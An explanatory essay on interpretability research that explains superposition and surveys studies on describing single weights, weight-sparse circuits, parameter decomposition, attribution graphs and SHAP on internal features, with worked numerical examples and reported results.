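Reading more of a language model's weights wouldn't explain much more, because a single weight rarely has a job that anyone could name. Apple's *The Super Weight* describes a rare weight in Meta's Llama-7B without which the model can't produce meaningful text. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including larger ones, does much less harm. This shows that the model needs the weight but doesn't explain what the weight does.

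### Three concepts in two units

A network can represent more concepts than it has units if it stores each concept as a pattern across several units. Researchers call this superposition. In an invented example, two units represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit detects law by computing −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2 and applying ReLU. The sum is about 1 for law and −0.5 for food or music, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. The detector works because most concepts are absent from most texts. If food and law occur together, the values of the two units are 0.5 and 0.87, and the detector's result falls to about 0.5.

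Neither of the detector's weights alone means "law". Without the −0.5, the detector would give about 0.75 for law and 0 for the other two concepts. Without the 0.87, it would give 0.25 for both law and music, so it couldn't distinguish them. Any weight that feeds unit 1 affects all three concepts. A concept therefore depends on several weights, which can each affect other concepts too. The order and scale of the units are also arbitrary.

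*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea, still a hypothesis, that an ordinary language model approximates a much larger, untangled network in which most weights are zero.

### One weight, one rule

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how many weights have a short description anyway. Their method handles one weight at a time:

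1. They set the weight to zero, which researchers call ablating it, and run the original and the altered model on the same text.
2. At each token, they measure how much the prediction of the next token changes. They keep the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. A second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that returns yes or no for any position in a text.
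4. A program scores the rules and keeps the best one.
5. The program scores that rule again on text that Gemini never saw.

For one weight in a model trained on Python code, the rule was simply that the current token is "import" or "from".

The scores use the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. L₀ is the loss of the original model, and L₁ is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere. L₂ is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule holds, and L₃ is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule doesn't hold.

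recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₃ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds gives a loss of 2.3001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else gives a loss of 2.3009, so the inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

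Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim guard against rules that are too broad by excluding those that hold at more than half of all positions. They also use the inverse for this purpose, but it doesn't catch a rule that is always true, which has a perfect recovery of 1 and a perfect inverse of 0. A rule that picks positions at random recovers about as much of the effect as the share of positions it covers, so under the one-half limit it recovers about 0.5 at most.

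The "import" weight scored a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

### Results on four small models

The researchers sampled nonzero weights from four models. Two are sparse, meaning that their developers forced most weights to be zero during training. These are the Python model, from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, and a model that Drori (2026) trained on a collection of simple stories for *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The other two are ordinary, or dense, models. Drori trained one on the same stories, and the other is Pythia-70m, which was trained on general text.

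| Model | Weights that are zero | Interpretable, text used to write the rule | Interpretable, one new text | Interpretable, ten new texts (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, sparse | About 99% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | About 98% | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | None | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | None | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero weights. For the robust rate, a weight counts only if its average score on ten new pieces of text is above the threshold by more than chance would explain. About one in eight weights in the dense models had a rule that fitted the text Gemini was shown, but almost none of these rules passed the strictest test. With 100 attempts per weight, some rule will often fit by chance.

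According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights have a short description. This range matches none of the columns, and the paper doesn't explain it. It lies between the sparse models' robust rates and their rates on one new text, so it may come from another version of the analysis. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which appears to be a conference abstract of the same study, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, both measured on one new text. The robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6% are the better summary, because a description that holds on only one new text may have held by chance.

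The order of the four models is more certain than the percentages. When the researchers replaced Gemini with other language models, the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points, but the order stayed the same.

The weights of dense models may have describable roles despite the low rates. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that the measurement is mostly noise. The rules are also limited because they are short Python functions, which can't easily test whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the Python model helps stop the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

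Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but they count the 98 or 99% that are zero. A zero weight needs no description, and having few connections does make a network easier to follow. Most of the nonzero weights, however, failed the test.

### What a rule leaves out

A rule describes when a weight matters but not what effect it has. The rule "the current token is import or from" doesn't specify which next words the weight makes more likely, or by how much. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge this limit.

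A weight's effect also depends on the weights around it. One unit in the sparse stories model responds to verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise the unit's activity on verbs like "said" and "shouted", three lower it on verbs like "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". The other ten respond to punctuation or particular words. A reader who had only one of these descriptions would understand little about the unit and even less about the model's output.

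Most importantly, these rules don't explain why the model gave one particular answer. A similar rule for the invented lender's weight of −0.8 would be "matters when the applicant has missed payments". That is accurate but doesn't help the refused applicant, who has missed none. With a complete set of accurate rules, the applicant would know which weights could have played a part in the refusal, but not how much each contributed.

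Removing the weights one at a time wouldn't reliably measure their contributions either. If two weights do the same job, removing only one may have little effect because the other still does it, as can happen with two input sentences that state the same figure.

Large models would also have too many descriptions to read through. If 0.4% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model had a reliable rule, the same share as in Pythia-70m, reading all 28 million rules at one a second would take about eleven months. A searchable catalogue is more sensible. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have built one, called Weightpedia, for the sparse Python model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, recommends it as a reference. Weightpedia could help a developer who already suspects a particular weight.

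### Training a model with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI designed their models to be easier to read. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many units.

Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code. For each task, they searched for the circuit, the smallest part of the model that could do the task while they held every other unit at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss.

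One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are units or the channels between them, and nine connections:

1. In an early layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Much later, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
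3. That value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

Here, unusually, a list of weights comes close to an explanation, because it has only nine weights and the researchers can say what they connect. The model could do the task with little more than this circuit, and removing the circuits made it much worse at their tasks.

A better test of understanding is to predict a mistake. The researchers found that the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. In a long nested list this average should fall, so the model should wrongly treat the list as flat. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

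Making a model of a given size sparser worsens its predictions. A larger model improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the model easy to interpret. Yan, Huang and colleagues report in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, and each took a researcher about a day.

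Drori repeated the main experiment and found smaller circuits in sparse models for most tasks, but also that a small, readable circuit can misrepresent the model. One test used a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned this. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

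In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori used only sentences about a man and a woman to search for circuits. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right in 81% of those cases. Those circuits probably just chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second person.

These results count against the search for circuits, not against sparse training. They are weaker evidence against OpenAI's own circuits, because Drori set the removed units to zero instead of their average and suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. Still, a developer can't tell from a tidy diagram alone whether the model works that way.

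### Splitting existing weights into components

Another approach keeps an ordinary model and looks for better units than single weights. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple components that add up to it. Each component reads one pattern from its input and writes one pattern to its output. A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the idea:

| | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 | Outputs for inputs 1 and 1 | Outputs for inputs 1 and −1 |
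|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, −2 |
| Component A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Component B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Component A responds when the two inputs are equal, and component B responds when they are opposite. The weight of 3 is the sum of 2 from A and 1 from B, so any description of it would combine what A does with what B does. For the inputs 1 and 1, we could delete B without changing the result.

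The same matrix could be split in many other ways, for example into one component per output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the components so that the model needs as few as possible for each input, and so that removing any combination of the unneeded ones barely changes the output. During training, a program searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

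On a model with four layers and 67 million weights, the method produced about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Many of the components have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to punctuation.

The clearest example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One group of components carries information about the princess's gender to the next position, and another marks a pronoun as likely after "lost". Removing one component from the first group changes the model's top prediction to "his".

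The researchers then looked for the components that matter for this one prediction, by two methods:

| Components kept | Probability of "her", all others removed | Probability of "her", others removed in the most damaging combination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six components offer an appealing explanation and even predict better than the whole model. But they can't counteract the other parts of the model that favour different words, as the full model must somehow do. The 150 components are a more faithful account, though still incomplete, and the researchers don't try to explain them all. The components in a short explanation can thus be enough to produce an answer without showing how the full model produces it.

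The most damaging combination is a severe test, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to pass every such test. Theirs failed under a longer search for damaging combinations. When they ran the model with only the components it needed for each input, it predicted text about as well as the original model did when it had used roughly a tenth of its training computation.

The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found a component that is active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)" and changed the pattern it writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, with some side effects. Ordinary additional training on 947 examples worked too, with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked an easy case. Even so, the components let them change the model's behaviour in a way that single weights usually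 don't.

### Larger models, one matrix at a time

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) apply the idea to bigger models, decomposing one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They tie each component to a recurring pattern of activity inside the model, and train the components to reproduce the output of the matrix instead of the output of the whole model.

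To test the components, they gave a language model four passages in which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with their components from Gemma, and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, with components that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues found in the same matrix. Although that older method had worked on the smaller model, Yan and colleagues also found that it didn't reproduce single matrices closely enough for their comparisons. Both teams were promoting their own methods and may have tuned the older one less carefully.

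Cao and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier research had shown that the model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. The new components matched these steps, although their training used no information about the known circuit.

Yan and colleagues split a matrix into two matrices that are mostly zeros, so that each component reads from and writes to only a few places. Their method needs less than 1% of the data that competing methods use, and one version needs none. They tested the method on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, and on all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, after further training to keep small errors from building up.

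None of these studies decomposes a whole model of current size. The single Qwen-3-8B matrix that Cao and colleagues decomposed has 36,864 components, so describing every matrix would again produce a list too long to read.

### Tracing one answer

Anthropic's attribution graphs, like the feature attributions for a refused loan, start from a single output. They trace it back through the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graphs are made of internal features, which are recurring patterns of activity inside the model, not inputs to it. For example, a feature might be active whenever a text is about Texas.

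The researchers first trained a replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million internal features of which only a few are active at a time. Then, for one prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and kept the most influential links.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that prepare the model to name a capital. Together, these features lead to "Austin". The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

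This explains a single answer much better than descriptions of weights do, because it includes the intermediate step, which someone has checked by changing it. But Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

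The links describe the replacement, which imitates the model with some errors. LIME has the same problem. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such replacements are hard to relate to the original model's weights. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than the pruned circuits but hasn't checked.

### SHAP on internal features

Internal features often have readable labels, which makes them appealing as inputs for SHAP. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this use of SHAP on GPT-2 small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict whether a sentence in a film review was positive from 32,768 internal features in one layer. They then used SHAP to divide the classifiers' outputs among the features.

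To see whether the contributions matched real effects, the researchers increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects:

| Ranking | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
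| SHAP, neural network classifier | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP only weakly indicated which features had large effects and did not reliably indicate their direction. For the neural network classifier, SHAP agreed much better with integrated gradients and gradient times input. The correlations among the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that they were right about GPT-2.

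A plain list of weights did best on direction because the experiment tested what happens when a feature increases, which is what a weight describes. The researchers averaged each feature's contributions over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, this average is the feature's weight times the small difference between the averages of two samples, and the sign of that difference is largely chance.

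Contributions for single sentences predicted the direction of effects better than the averages did, but their correlation with the measured effects was still only about 0.1. The researchers also edited sentences themselves, so they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed internal features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

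The experiment also compares SHAP contributions, which explain the classifiers, with effects measured in GPT-2, which may use the same internal features differently. For the linear classifier, the contributions describe the classifier exactly but give little information about GPT-2. To explain GPT-2, a developer would have to change the feature inside it and look at the result, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas.
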